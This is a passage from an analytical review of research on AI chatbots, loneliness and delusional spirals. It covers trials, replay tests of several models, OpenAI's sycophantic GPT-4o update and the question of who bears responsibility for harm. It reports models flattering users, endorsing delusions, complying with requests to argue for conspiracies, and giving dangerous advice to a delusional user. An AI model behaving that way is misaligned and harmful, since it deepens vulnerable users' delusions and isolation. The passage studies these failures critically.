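*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) reports the most favourable results. In its week-long study, participants felt less lonely after each daily session with a companion chatbot than before it. On four of the seven days, they were also significantly less lonely after the session than a control group. Participants had predicted less relief than they got, which makes it harder to attribute the result to high expectations. The journal version (2026) also reports a correlation in reviews of companion apps that is consistent with these findings.

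However, the week-long analysis included only people who completed all seven days. If people who found the chatbot tiresome or upsetting dropped out, those who remained would look better off than the group that started. The study also measured loneliness right after a conversation, when any relief should be greatest. A chatbot can make someone feel less lonely that evening even if a year of regular use leaves them with fewer friends.

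*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) spent three weeks comparing people who talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day with people who played word games instead. Word games are a good control because they gave the second group a new daily activity too. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or their relationships with other people. However, the chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect socially after one and two weeks. Talking to the chatbot may have encouraged them to seek company, or it may have left their need for company unmet.

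Most of the remaining evidence comes from three larger projects. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a project by OpenAI and MIT. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest project.

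| Trial | What chance decided | Length | Started | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice; type of topic | 4 weeks | 2,539 | 39% |
| Kirk and colleagues, daily conversations | How strongly the AI sought a relationship; topic; memory | 4 weeks | 2,028 | 89% |
| Kirk and colleagues, single conversation | The same | 1 session, with a survey a month later | 1,506 | 87% |
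| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days without AI, or 1 day | 2 weeks | 625 | 80% |

### The OpenAI-MIT trial

Fang and colleagues asked participants to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. By the end, the 981 who finished were slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Since everyone had a chatbot, we can't tell whether it caused either change. Holidays or the time of year could have caused both.

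The differences between the randomised groups were small. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, the two voice groups ended 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than the text group. People assigned personal topics, such as what they were grateful for, ended 0.03 points higher than those who chose their own.

Even these comparisons are less reliable because the researchers adjusted for how long each person talked, which the condition affected. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, while people with text averaged 4.4. Comparing voice and text users who talked for the same time may therefore mean comparing ordinary voice users with unusually keen text users.

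The most worrying result is observational, because participants chose how long to talk to the chatbot. Those who talked for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot emotionally, even after adjustment for their starting levels. The largest link was with dependence, which was 0.10 points higher on a 5-point scale for each standard deviation of extra daily time. But someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked for longer, and adjusting for her loneliness at the start would not account for that.

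The 61% dropout is another reason for caution. Some participants chose to leave, and the researchers excluded others for missing daily tasks or surveys, so the final group consists of people who could keep up a routine for a month.

### The trials of relationship-seeking AI

Kirk and colleagues altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm, joked and claimed to have feelings. In the main trial, British adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday.

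The relationship-seeking versions made people more attached. On scales from 0 to 100, they added 6 points to people's sadness when conversations ended and nearly 6 to their interest in future AI companionship. Attachment was strongest with moderately warm versions, and the warmest put some people off.

Talking to a warm chatbot rather than a cold one did not measurably change participants' emotional or social health on average. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. For social health, which combined loneliness and social connectedness, it was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. The narrow intervals and the 89% completion rate make this strong evidence that a few minutes a day with a warm chatbot leaves the average adult about as lonely as the same time with a cold one. The result doesn't show how either compares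 with using no chatbot.

The conversation topic mattered a little more. People assigned to discuss their feelings ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people assigned to discuss politics. To find out whether discussing feelings had done harm or only failed to provide a benefit, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people in the second trial, who had talked to the AI only once. Relative to them, the politics group had improved, while the feelings group was no different. That suggests a missed benefit, but the comparison is observational because people were not randomly assigned to the two trials.

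The researchers also looked for people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. Relationship-seeking AI produced one extra case for every 23 people who used it instead of the colder versions. Among people who had emotional conversations with it, there was one extra case for every 11, compared with people who discussed politics with the colder versions. The label describes changes in participants' ratings over four weeks, not an illness. But a product that makes people want more of it creates one half of the loop in the fourth explanation, even if it doesn't affect loneliness at first.

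### Giving up AI for two weeks

Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing whether AI use makes people lonely. They recruited Americans who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and assigned them to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. A browser extension blocked 36 AI assistants.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group (p = 0.03). Two weeks after the experiment ended, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt better supported, but their mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

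An effect of 0.10 is small. If loneliness follows a bell curve and we call the loneliest 20% of people "very lonely", a shift of that size would reduce that share to about 17%. The estimate is also imprecise, because the researchers planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3 or more.

Another reason for doubt is that participants knew which group they were in, and people who have given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable. The groups also dropped out at different rates. 26% of the one-day group left before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group, perhaps partly because those who kept to the two weeks earned an $80 bonus while the one-day group earned $5.71. However, about a fifth of those who finished the two weeks had used AI during them, which would tend to make the measured effect too small.

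Most participants (84%) mainly used ChatGPT for productivity. The researchers think people had been asking it for things they would otherwise have asked someone else. During the two weeks, some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead. If the researchers are right, a chatbot can make someone slightly lonelier without being anything like a friend to them.

A simple dose effect would predict that people benefit more from stopping if they have held a ChatGPT account for longer or use it for longer each day. The trial found a larger benefit for people with older accounts, but not for those with heavier daily use. It excluded anyone unwilling to stop for $40 a week, and these may be the most attached users.

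There is now randomised evidence that using AI can make people a little lonelier, though it comes from general assistants used mostly for work. Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026) warn in *AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI in Mental Health Care* against applying findings about one kind of chatbot to another, and a companion app could have a larger, smaller or opposite effect. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is observational, but the claim is easy to believe. Most likely, then, loneliness and chatbot use each weakly increase the other, and confounders add to the link between them.

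### When a product changes for everyone at once

Trials last weeks, but the harms in this report often took months to develop. A natural experiment can cover a longer period. When a company changes its product for everyone on a date that users did not choose, researchers can compare people before and after. The timing does not depend on whether a particular user was becoming lonelier, so reverse causation is much less of a problem.

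Loneliness can also change for other reasons, so a good natural experiment needs a group that the change in access did not affect. Suppose a company bars under-18s from its chatbot, and average loneliness among the 17-year-olds it barred then falls from 50 to 46 on a 100-point scale. Among its 19-year-old users, who keep access, it falls from 48 to 47. Loneliness fell by 4 points in the younger group and 1 point in the older group, so the estimated effect of the ban is a 3-point fall. This estimate is right only if loneliness would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the ban.

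Character.AI made roughly this change in November 2025, when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. To use the ban as a test, researchers would need surveys of the same teenagers, and of slightly older users, from before and after it. Zhang and colleagues were surveying Character.AI users at the time, but their study can't be used to estimate the ban's effect because they surveyed only adults and had no access to information about changes to the platform.

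Even with the right surveys, a finding of no effect would be hard to interpret. A teenager who loses Character.AI can open ChatGPT or give a false age, whereas Zhao and colleagues blocked dozens of services at once. The ban might therefore have no measurable effect on loneliness even if chatbots do cause it. (Whether a ban is good policy is a separate matter.)

Replika's changes to its companions in 2023 offer a different kind of test. In February the company removed erotic role play, and many users described the change as losing a partner. The following month it restored the feature for people who had joined before February. In principle this is the dechallenge and rechallenge used in drug safety, where doctors withdraw a drug and then give it again to see whether symptoms stop and return, applied to a whole population. If the feature had been harming people, those who lost it should have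 improved and then worsened when it came back, while newcomers who never had it should have shown neither change.

The users' grief is good evidence of attachment, but it doesn't settle that question, because people can be distressed at losing something whether it was helping or harming them. Smokers, for example, feel worse in the first week after they quit. Kirk and colleagues, writing almost three years after the Replika change, described the evidence of distress after outages and service changes as circumstantial. A better test would have measured users' loneliness, sleep and time with other people, starting before February 2023 and continuing until after the first shock had passed.

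### Why 981 people are too few for rare harms

None of these trials was large enough to detect something as rare as psychosis. Suppose that none of the 981 people who completed the OpenAI-MIT trial had a severe crisis. (The researchers monitored use and saw no extreme cases, but they did not report a count of crises, so this is hypothetical.) It would be natural to conclude that the chatbot was safe. But if each person had a risk p of a crisis, the chance of seeing none would be:

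(1 − p)^981

If the true risk were 0.3%, the chance of the trial having no crises would be about 5%. By the usual standard, a trial with no crises therefore could not exclude a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or roughly 1 person in 330. A shortcut called the rule of three gives this limit: if nothing happens to n people, the upper limit on the rate is about 3 ÷ n.

That limit is very high. Among 1.2 billion weekly users, 0.3% would be 3.6 million people. At the background rate of 26.6 per 100,000 a year, about 2 people in 100,000 would have a first episode of psychosis in any four weeks. At that rate, the trial's 981 participants would have an average of 0.02 cases, and the trial could not exclude a risk 150 times as high.

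Even this is generous, because it counts only people who finished the study. Someone hospitalized in the second week would have stopped filling in surveys and would be among the 1,558 people missing from the results. To draw any conclusions about severe harm, researchers have to find out what happened to the people who dropped out.

Pooling the trials would help only a little. If the roughly 1,800 people who completed the main trial by Kirk and colleagues were added, and none of them had a crisis either, the upper limit on the crisis rate would fall to about 0.1%. Detecting a doubling of the risk of psychosis over four weeks would require about a million people in each group, with around 20 cases in one and 40 in the other.

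Loneliness is much easier to study than a rare event because everyone has some amount of it. All 981 participants contribute information about average loneliness, but almost none of them would have a rare event to report.

### From loneliness to severe harm

Researchers might still learn about severe harms from mild ones. If chatbots make the average user a little lonelier, they may also push a few people who were already close to a crisis into one. Suppose people are in danger only above a level of loneliness that 1 in 1,000 now exceed. If loneliness follows a bell curve and everyone becomes 0.1 standard deviations lonelier, a shift too small for most people to notice, the number of people in danger rises by about 40%.

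The calculation assumes that the bell curve still holds at the extreme, that everyone shifts by the same amount, and that loneliness itself creates the danger. None of the trials tested these assumptions. Isolation plausibly contributes to some psychotic episodes and suicides, but psychosis is not just extreme loneliness, and replies that confirm a delusion may harm people without first making them lonelier.

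A reassuring average can also hide severe harm to a few people, just as an average relative risk can. If a chatbot made 1 user in 1,000 worse by 5 standard deviations, which would be catastrophic for that person, the average would move by only 0.005 standard deviations. The confidence interval for emotional health in the relationship-seeking trial extended ten times as far. Averages can hide benefits too. Hudon, Bhat and colleagues mention a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which a small subgroup said the chatbot had interrupted their suicidal thoughts. An average of loneliness scores would not reveal that subgroup.

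Randomised trials are also unlikely ever to cover the exposure that worries psychiatrists most. Participants in the OpenAI-MIT trial talked to ChatGPT for about five minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. The 34-year-old man in the invented case talked for six hours, and no ethics board would let researchers assign people to spend that long each day with a chatbot that agrees with their delusions.

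In the trials, giving up AI made ordinary users slightly less lonely, so it is reasonable to think that some of his isolation came from the product. It is unknown whether the effect would be much larger at six hours a day, but heavier daily users gained no more from stopping than lighter users did, which is a reason not to assume so.

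## Separating the model's behaviour from the design of the product

When a trial on people would be unethical, researchers can still experiment on the chatbot. The basic method is to keep the user's messages fixed, change one thing about the system and compare the replies. Suppose a researcher has the log of the 34-year-old man who worried about the vans. She can run a replay test, sending his messages to the model he used and to a newer one, and count how often each agrees that his former employer is watching him. She can also run an ablation, keeping the same model but removing one part of the product, such as the memory feature that brought the vans back into other chats.

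She could also vary the persona, the length of the conversation, or the system prompt. The system prompt is a set of instructions that a company puts before every conversation and users don't normally see. A model can answer the same message differently each time, so she needs many replies from each version.

She also needs a rule for what counts as endorsing a delusion. The codebook in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) counts a chatbot's message only if it explicitly shows belief in something impossible or extremely implausible. It excludes fiction, jokes and common beliefs such as astrology. A reply that agreed about the vans might not count, because employers do occasionally have people watched. A looser rule would count that reply, but also more harmless ones.

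### A two-by-two example

Suppose the researcher tests two models, each with and without memory. The invented figures below are the percentage of replies that endorse the delusion.

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 60% |
| Model B | 5% | 10% |

Memory adds 40 points to model A's rate and only 5 to model B's. The average of these effects, 22.5 points, is far from both. The effect of the model also depends on memory, since switching from A to B lowers the rate by 15 points without memory and by 50 points with it.

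If a company sells model A with memory, it could cut the 60% to 20% by removing the memory, or to 10% by switching the model. These reductions add up to 90 points, more than the original 60, because the two causes interact. Compared with the safest version, model A alone adds 15 points and memory alone adds 5. The other 35 appear only when the company combines them, so neither the model nor the product alone accounts for the whole difference.

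An engineer who tested memory only on model B would probably call it harmless. With 100 replies in each cell, she could not be confident that memory had any effect, because chance could easily produce the difference between 5% and 10%. The same number of replies would be enough to show that memory affects model A more.

### Replaying conversations on different models

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) varied only the model. They used GPT-5 to turn 18 reported cases of harm, including suicides, psychosis and eating disorders, into 2,160 scenarios with scripted user messages that became steadily more alarming. They sent the same messages to four models without a system prompt, and another OpenAI model judged whether each reply made the situation better or worse. On average, GPT-5 improved the situation in 86.7% of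 its replies, compared with 25.8% for Euryale, a model people often use for role play.

None of the models was tested inside a product, so the gap of about 61 points comes from the models. Its exact size is less certain, because GPT-5 wrote the messages and a smaller relative of GPT-5 graded the answers. The paper also attributes 96.1% of the variation in outcomes to "system-level factors" and 3.1% to user demographics. The 96.1% includes the type of harm and the stage of the crisis, which are facts about the user's situation, so not all of it is due to the model. The demographics covered only age, gender and income, not things like isolation and sleep.

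*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to the two-by-two. A researcher played Lee, a depressed, withdrawn user, in a 116-turn conversation with ChatGPT. By the end, the chatbot claimed to be conscious and Lee believed he could edit reality. The team then sent test messages from Lee to five models, with none of this conversation, its first 50 turns, or all of it as context. Human raters scored the replies for risk from 0 to 3.

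GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 with part of it and 2.12 with all of it. With more history, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 instead did more to question Lee's beliefs, show concern for him and point him toward help. The same conversation made one model more dangerous and two others safer, so a long history isn't dangerous in itself. However, the study used only one story, and nearly always one reply for each combination.

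For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts from 18 people who said that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. They cut the transcripts into stretches of up to 20 messages and had other models write the next reply in each. Newer models were not always safer. GPT-4 Turbo showed delusional behaviours, such as endorsing the user's delusion, in 32.3% of the tests, its successor GPT-4o in 50.3%, and the much newer GPT-5.4 in 15.6%.

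Longer histories also made GPT-5.4 worse, by roughly 4 points for every 100 earlier messages, whereas Nicholls and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 improved as the history grew. One possible reason is that Lee's story becomes so clearly delusional that more of it makes his illness easier to recognise, while a real conversation can drift between topics for hundreds of messages. But the two studies also used different models and measures.

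An average can hide how early in a conversation a model changes its response. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the user's messages as a possible sign of illness only after a long exchange. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so early, but it then advised him to stop talking to it before it had done much to test his beliefs against reality.

In *DelusionEval*, the original replies in the transcripts, most of them from GPT-4o, showed delusional behaviours 86.2% of the time, but the rate was only 50.3% when the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same messages. Moore and colleagues think the product may have contributed to this gap, since the rerun had no ChatGPT system prompt and no memory of other chats. But the researchers had also picked these stretches of conversation because the original replies were harmful, and that selection could produce a gap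 by itself. If a model endorses a delusion half the time and a researcher keeps only the conversations in which it did so, the original rate will be close to 100% and the rerun rate will be about 50%, even if the product made no difference.

Companies can respond to problems in long conversations by changing the model or the product. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a 40-turn test in which OpenAI compared two versions of GPT-5 on conversations about suicide and self-harm. The August 2025 version gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation grew longer, while the October version stayed more stable. In 2023, Microsoft responded to a similar problem with its Bing chatbot by temporarily capping the length of sessions.

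### The same model inside and outside ChatGPT

Most replay tests use a model's API, the interface for software developers, and so bypass the product that ordinary users see. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They ran 20-turn conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both through the API and by pasting messages into ChatGPT by hand. Another AI model played the user, and two research assistants graded every reply.

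GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in ChatGPT. It also referred the user to outside help only a fortieth as often. GPT-5, however, behaved slightly worse in ChatGPT. Something in the product seems to have made GPT-4o safer and GPT-5 a little less safe, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it was the system prompt, a moderation filter or something else. They ran only 14 conversations in each of the four settings, the graders agreed only moderately, and the comparison relies on OpenAI's statement that the API versions matched the ones in ChatGPT.

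A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. In mid-August 2025, the API version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive on the same 14 opening prompts. By early October, positive behaviour outweighed negative by a similar margin. A case report that names "GPT-5" without giving the date may therefore leave out the most useful fact about the model.

The best-known test of ChatGPT as users meet it is *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, published in JAMA Psychiatry by Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026). They wrote 79 messages that reflected psychotic symptoms such as paranoia and grandiosity, and 79 ordinary messages of similar length and style. In late August 2025, they sent each message in a new chat to the free version of ChatGPT and to two paid versions, one running GPT-4o and the other GPT-5. Clinicians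 rated each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced it.

All three versions did much worse on the psychotic messages. The free version's odds of a worse rating were 26 times as high for psychotic messages as for ordinary ones in an analysis that combined all three versions, and 43 times as high in an analysis of the free version alone. That is why Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) gives 43, while Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, gives 26. A poor reply is less than 26 times as likely, though, because 26 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If 4% of ordinary messages got a poor reply, an odds ratio of 26 would imply a rate of 52% for psychotic ones, which is 13 times as high.

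Amandeep Jutla, the psychiatrist who commented on Ms. A's case, co-wrote the study. He told Dolan that the only meaningful difference was between the free version and the paid version of GPT-5, whose odds ratio was about 9. The researchers saw only the finished products, so that difference could come from the underlying model, the settings around it, or both.

The JAMA Psychiatry study found no significant difference between GPT-4o and the paid GPT-5, whereas Kirgis and colleagues found about three times as much harmful behaviour in GPT-4o when they tested both in ChatGPT. The two results may not conflict, because the JAMA Psychiatry estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference between the models, and testing single messages can't reveal a difference that appears only over 20 turns.

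### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case of a fault in the model itself is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them so readily that many complained.

The fault began in training, which can reward a model for agreeing because people tend to like agreement. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) describe this in *Technological folie à deux* as the failure of a substitute measure. A company can't directly measure whether a reply is good for someone in the long run, so it trains the model on something easier to measure, such as whether people give the reply a thumbs-up.

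OpenAI's account, from May 2025, fits this explanation. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users both looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and went ahead with the update.

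OpenAI fixed the sycophancy by bringing back the previous version of the model, while the rest of ChatGPT stayed much the same. This is the best evidence that the fault lay in the model. The product also played some part. OpenAI first edited the system prompt, which it said reduced much of the problem, and it acknowledged that memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases. None of this shows how many people, if any, the update harmed.

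Withdrawing the update did not make GPT-4o safe. Nicholls and colleagues tested the original version from May 2024 and found that it praised Lee only mildly, scoring 1.00 out of 3 for sycophancy, which they defined as flattery. But it scored 2.13 for accepting his delusions as true, so a test for flattery alone would have missed most of the problem. The researchers suggest that later updates amplified an existing weakness, but say the surge in reported cases in 2025 may partly reflect greater attention.

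OpenAI brought GPT-4o back soon after users protested its replacement, then retired it in 2026. The warmth and agreeableness that worried psychiatrists may have been part of what those users missed.

### When the user can answer back

Dohnány and colleagues argue that the harm develops in the exchange between the chatbot and the user, so looking at the chatbot alone can't explain it. They describe a technological version of *folie à deux*, the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. The man mentions the vans tentatively, the chatbot treats his suspicion as reasonable, and he writes his next message with more confidence. The model bases each reply on the conversation so far, which now contains more text in which the surveillance is real, so it is more likely to agree again. Other writers call this an amplification spiral or a delusional spiral.

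To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues had copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, play both the user and the chatbot in 300 conversations. Paranoia on either side tended to increase paranoia on the other, so the loop can arise between two copies of that model. Real people may respond differently.

If harm develops this way, replay tests have a serious weakness. The man's fortieth message responded to what the chatbot had already told him. If the chatbot had disagreed with him early on, he might have dropped the subject, argued, or moved to another chatbot. A replay test sends his original fortieth message anyway, along with the earlier replies that encouraged him. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a model they tested might never have reached that point in a conversation of its own.

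How much this matters depends on the user. In the two-by-two example, the rates with memory are 60% for model A and 10% for model B. Suppose the man is ready to bring up the vans five times.

- If he drops the subject as soon as a reply disagrees, the chance that he gets five endorsements in a row is 0.6^5, or about 8%, with model A. With model B it is 0.1^5, or 0.001%.
- If he ignores disagreement and remembers only the endorsements, the chance that he gets at least one is 1 − 0.4^5, or 99%, with model A. With model B it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%.

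Model A is six times as likely as model B to endorse the delusion in a single reply. That ratio grows to nearly 8,000 for the first kind of user and shrinks to 2.4 for the second. The calculation assumes that replies are independent of each other, which is inconsistent with the feedback-loop account, but it shows why the same safety improvement could help one user enormously and another only a little.

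One solution is to simulate a user who reacts. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had AI models play both sides of 23,400 conversations. They varied the simulated user's character, the assistant's social style and whether the assistant had memory, and measured how often the user treated the assistant as having a mind, for example by asking what it thought. The share of such messages rose by 13.4 percentage points when the user was made anxious about attachment, but by only 1.0 when the assistant was made sycophantic.

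The user's "needs" in this study were instructions to an AI model, and models tend to act out the character they are given, so the results are weak evidence that a lonely person's needs matter much more than the chatbot's manner. Attachment anxiety had an effect of 24.0 points when Claude Haiku 5.5 played the user and 1.6 when GPT-6.1 Sol did. Memory raised the measure by 9.2 points with GPT-6.1 Sol as the user and had no effect with another model. Yan and colleagues also cite a comparison in which the AI's characteristics mattered much more to real users than to simulated ones. They did not measure harm, and they warn against reading the result as evidence that a sycophantic assistant is safe.

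Experiments with real people avoid this problem. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) randomly assigned participants to talk to one of four models. In some conversations, the model's task was to argue for a conspiracy theory. GPT-5.2 complied 21.4% of the time, compared with 88% to 97% for Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Models therefore still differ when a real person can answer back. But Claude Opus 4.5, the previous version, had been one of the two safest models with Lee, so good behaviour on one kind of false belief may not carry over to another.

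Developers may also be able to interrupt the loop. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes a system that scores how delusional the user's language has become and uses the score when generating its next reply. Using the score substantially weakened the escalation. A company could add such a score to its product without waiting for a better model.

Records of real use have the opposite problem to scripted tests, because the user, model and product all vary at once. In 2026, Anthropic published a study of how conversations with its chatbot Claude might disempower people by distorting their beliefs, values or actions. Nicholls and colleagues report that it found severe potential for "reality distortion" at a rate comparable to OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Neither rate shows how much the model contributed, and their similarity doesn't show that Claude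 and ChatGPT are equally safe, since the two companies used different definitions and methods.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

*AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that whether an output does harm often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A model that drafts a persuasive email, for example, can't tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposes three layers of testing: what the system can do, how people interact with it, and how it affects society. A replay test covers only what the system can do.

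*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats the chatbot format itself as a design choice. It argues that a fluent conversation partner that gives one confident answer invites more trust than it deserves, and that companies could build more specialised tools instead. On this view, even a perfect replay test leaves the most important product decision, the choice to build a chatbot, unexamined.

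Delusional conversations illustrate the point about context well. When a user in the tests by Nicholls and colleagues described his reflection as a malevolent being, Grok 4.1 Fast told him to drive an iron nail through the mirror while reciting a psalm backwards. That would be a good line in a horror game and a dangerous one for a frightened man at three in the morning. (Courts face a related difficulty in separating an app's design from its expression.)

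Some behaviours are unsafe in nearly every setting. When a user proposed cutting off his family to focus on "the mission", Grok gave him practical steps, including blocking their messages and changing his phone number. That would probably be a bad default answer in any product for the general public. Missing context doesn't excuse it either, because Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 received the same messages with no more information and scored far lower for risk.

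Researchers can measure how often a model endorses a delusion when the user seems sincere. That rate is a property of the model, at least for a given kind of conversation, but whether it is low enough depends on the product and its users. A rate of 10% might do little harm in a coding tool, where users rarely express delusions, and a great deal in a companion app for lonely people who stay up all night talking to it.

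## Deciding who should answer for the harm

Even if an experiment showed exactly how much a model's replies had added to a man's delusion, people would still have to decide whether the company that made the model should answer for it. Causing a harm isn't enough to make someone responsible. Suppose the 34-year-old man who worried about the vans would have stayed well if he had kept his job. His former employer then helped to cause his delusion by laying him off, but few people would blame the employer if the layoff was fair and nobody could have guessed what would follow. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that blame requires both causation and a faulty action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility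 share: a causal connection to the outcome, the ability to consider what might follow, and the freedom to act differently.

People may also have to answer for harms they did not cause. Parents may have to pay for a window their child broke, and a chief executive may have to explain a fault in code she never saw. Cooper and colleagues note that a party may have to answer because it has money, can explain what happened, or holds a particular position in an organisation. They follow the political scientist Mark Bovens in defining accountability as an enforceable obligation to explain and justify oneself to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, that can pass judgment and may impose a penalty. The duties to explain a harm, pay for it and accept blame for it are separate, and may fall on different parties.

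### Five criteria applied to six parties

A second invented case involves more parties. A school requires its pupils to do their homework with a study app. A small company built the app on a large AI company's model, gave it a friendly persona and a memory, and left it available all night. The large company had found in testing that the model tends to endorse delusions in long conversations, but did not warn its customers. A 16-year-old girl talks to the app until three in the morning for most of a term, and it agrees with her that her classmates are plotting against her. Her parents notice that she is tired and has stopped seeing friends. They take her to a doctor, who refers her to a mental health service with a five-month waiting list. In the fourth month of the wait, a hospital admits her with psychosis.

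The table applies five criteria that people commonly use to decide who should answer.

| | Control | Knowledge of the risk | Reasonable standard | Benefit | Ability to prevent it cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The replies | Its tests found the fault | Fell short: gave no warning | Fees from the app company | One fix would reach every app |
| App developer | Persona, memory, hours | Should have tested long chats | Fell short: ran no such test | Subscriptions | Could close the app at night |
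| School | Which app pupils must use | Knew its pupils, not the model | Fell short if it asked nothing about safety | Cheaper tutoring | Could demand a night-time lock |
| Girl | Her messages, less so as she fell ill | Very little | No lapse for her age | Help with homework | Little, once ill |
| Parents | Bedtime, up to a point | Saw the tiredness, not the chats | Sought help | Little | Could take the phone, if they knew why |
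| Health service | Its waiting list, within its budget | Had the referral | Depends on its funding | None | Costly, but helps other patients too |

A user's control can change over time. The girl chose to open the app in the first week, but by the third month she was ill, so her early choices are better evidence of her responsibility than her later ones. Institutions can also take control away from users. Ghosh and colleagues argue that institutional mandates are making reliance on chatbots normal, and a pupil who must use the app for homework can't avoid it.

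What a party ought to have known depends partly on when it acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm when such programs were new, and lost control of it because it copied itself faster than he expected. Nobody would accept his failure to foresee this as an excuse now. Similarly, a company that launched a chatbot in 2022 could more plausibly say that it hadn't foreseen delusional spirals than one that launched in 2026. But a company shouldn't be excused because it chose not to test, since the companies that tested least would then be the least responsible.

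A reasonable standard is roughly what a careful party in the same role would have done. This is hard to set for a young industry, because every company may be skipping the same cheap test. Comparing each one with its competitors would then excuse them all, so the standard has to include obvious precautions that nobody has taken yet.

Who benefited is a better guide to who should pay for harm than to who is at fault. One could argue that the London bus company should pay for the lamp-post because it kept the fares, even though its driver was not negligent. The girl also benefited from the app, but that is no reason to blame her.

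The last criterion comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should aim to minimise the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do so is to put the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it most cheaply, even if that party wasn't at fault. That party then has a reason to prevent similar accidents.

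The cheapest cost avoider depends on which harms one counts. Suppose the study app would lead to 10 hospital admissions a year if nothing changed. The developer could prevent 8 of them by closing the app at night, at a cost of $200,000, or $25,000 per admission. The health service could prevent 4 by shortening its waiting list, at a cost of $5 million, or $1.25 million per admission, so the developer is by far the cheaper avoider. But the shorter list might also prevent 396 crises unrelated to the app, which anyone who starts from the app will tend to leave out. If those are counted, the health service's cost falls to $12,500 per crisis.

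On these facts, the two companies are the most responsible, and the school bears a fair share. But a small change in the facts could shift much of that responsibility. If the model maker had warned the developer about long conversations and forbidden it to offer the model to children, most of the fault would lie with the developer. In *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026) propose a similar division for psychiatric care in Europe, based on control and preventability. Developers would answer for design, validation and foreseeable misuse, and the organisations that deploy a tool would answer for things like training, monitoring and escalation. They expect that more than one party will often be at fault.

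### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The girl's parents might still get no answer, even if everyone involved tells the truth. The model maker could say that it never designed the product for children, the developer could say that it didn't train the model, and the school could say that it relied on the developer.

So many people contribute to a computer system that it may be unclear who is to blame when it causes harm. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this as the problem of many hands and found it at four levels. A company may have no one person who makes all the decisions about a product. Separate teams write its parts, the software depends on other software, and a fault may lie in the hardware or in its connection to the code. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, add that developers now reuse whole trained models, each already built by many people.

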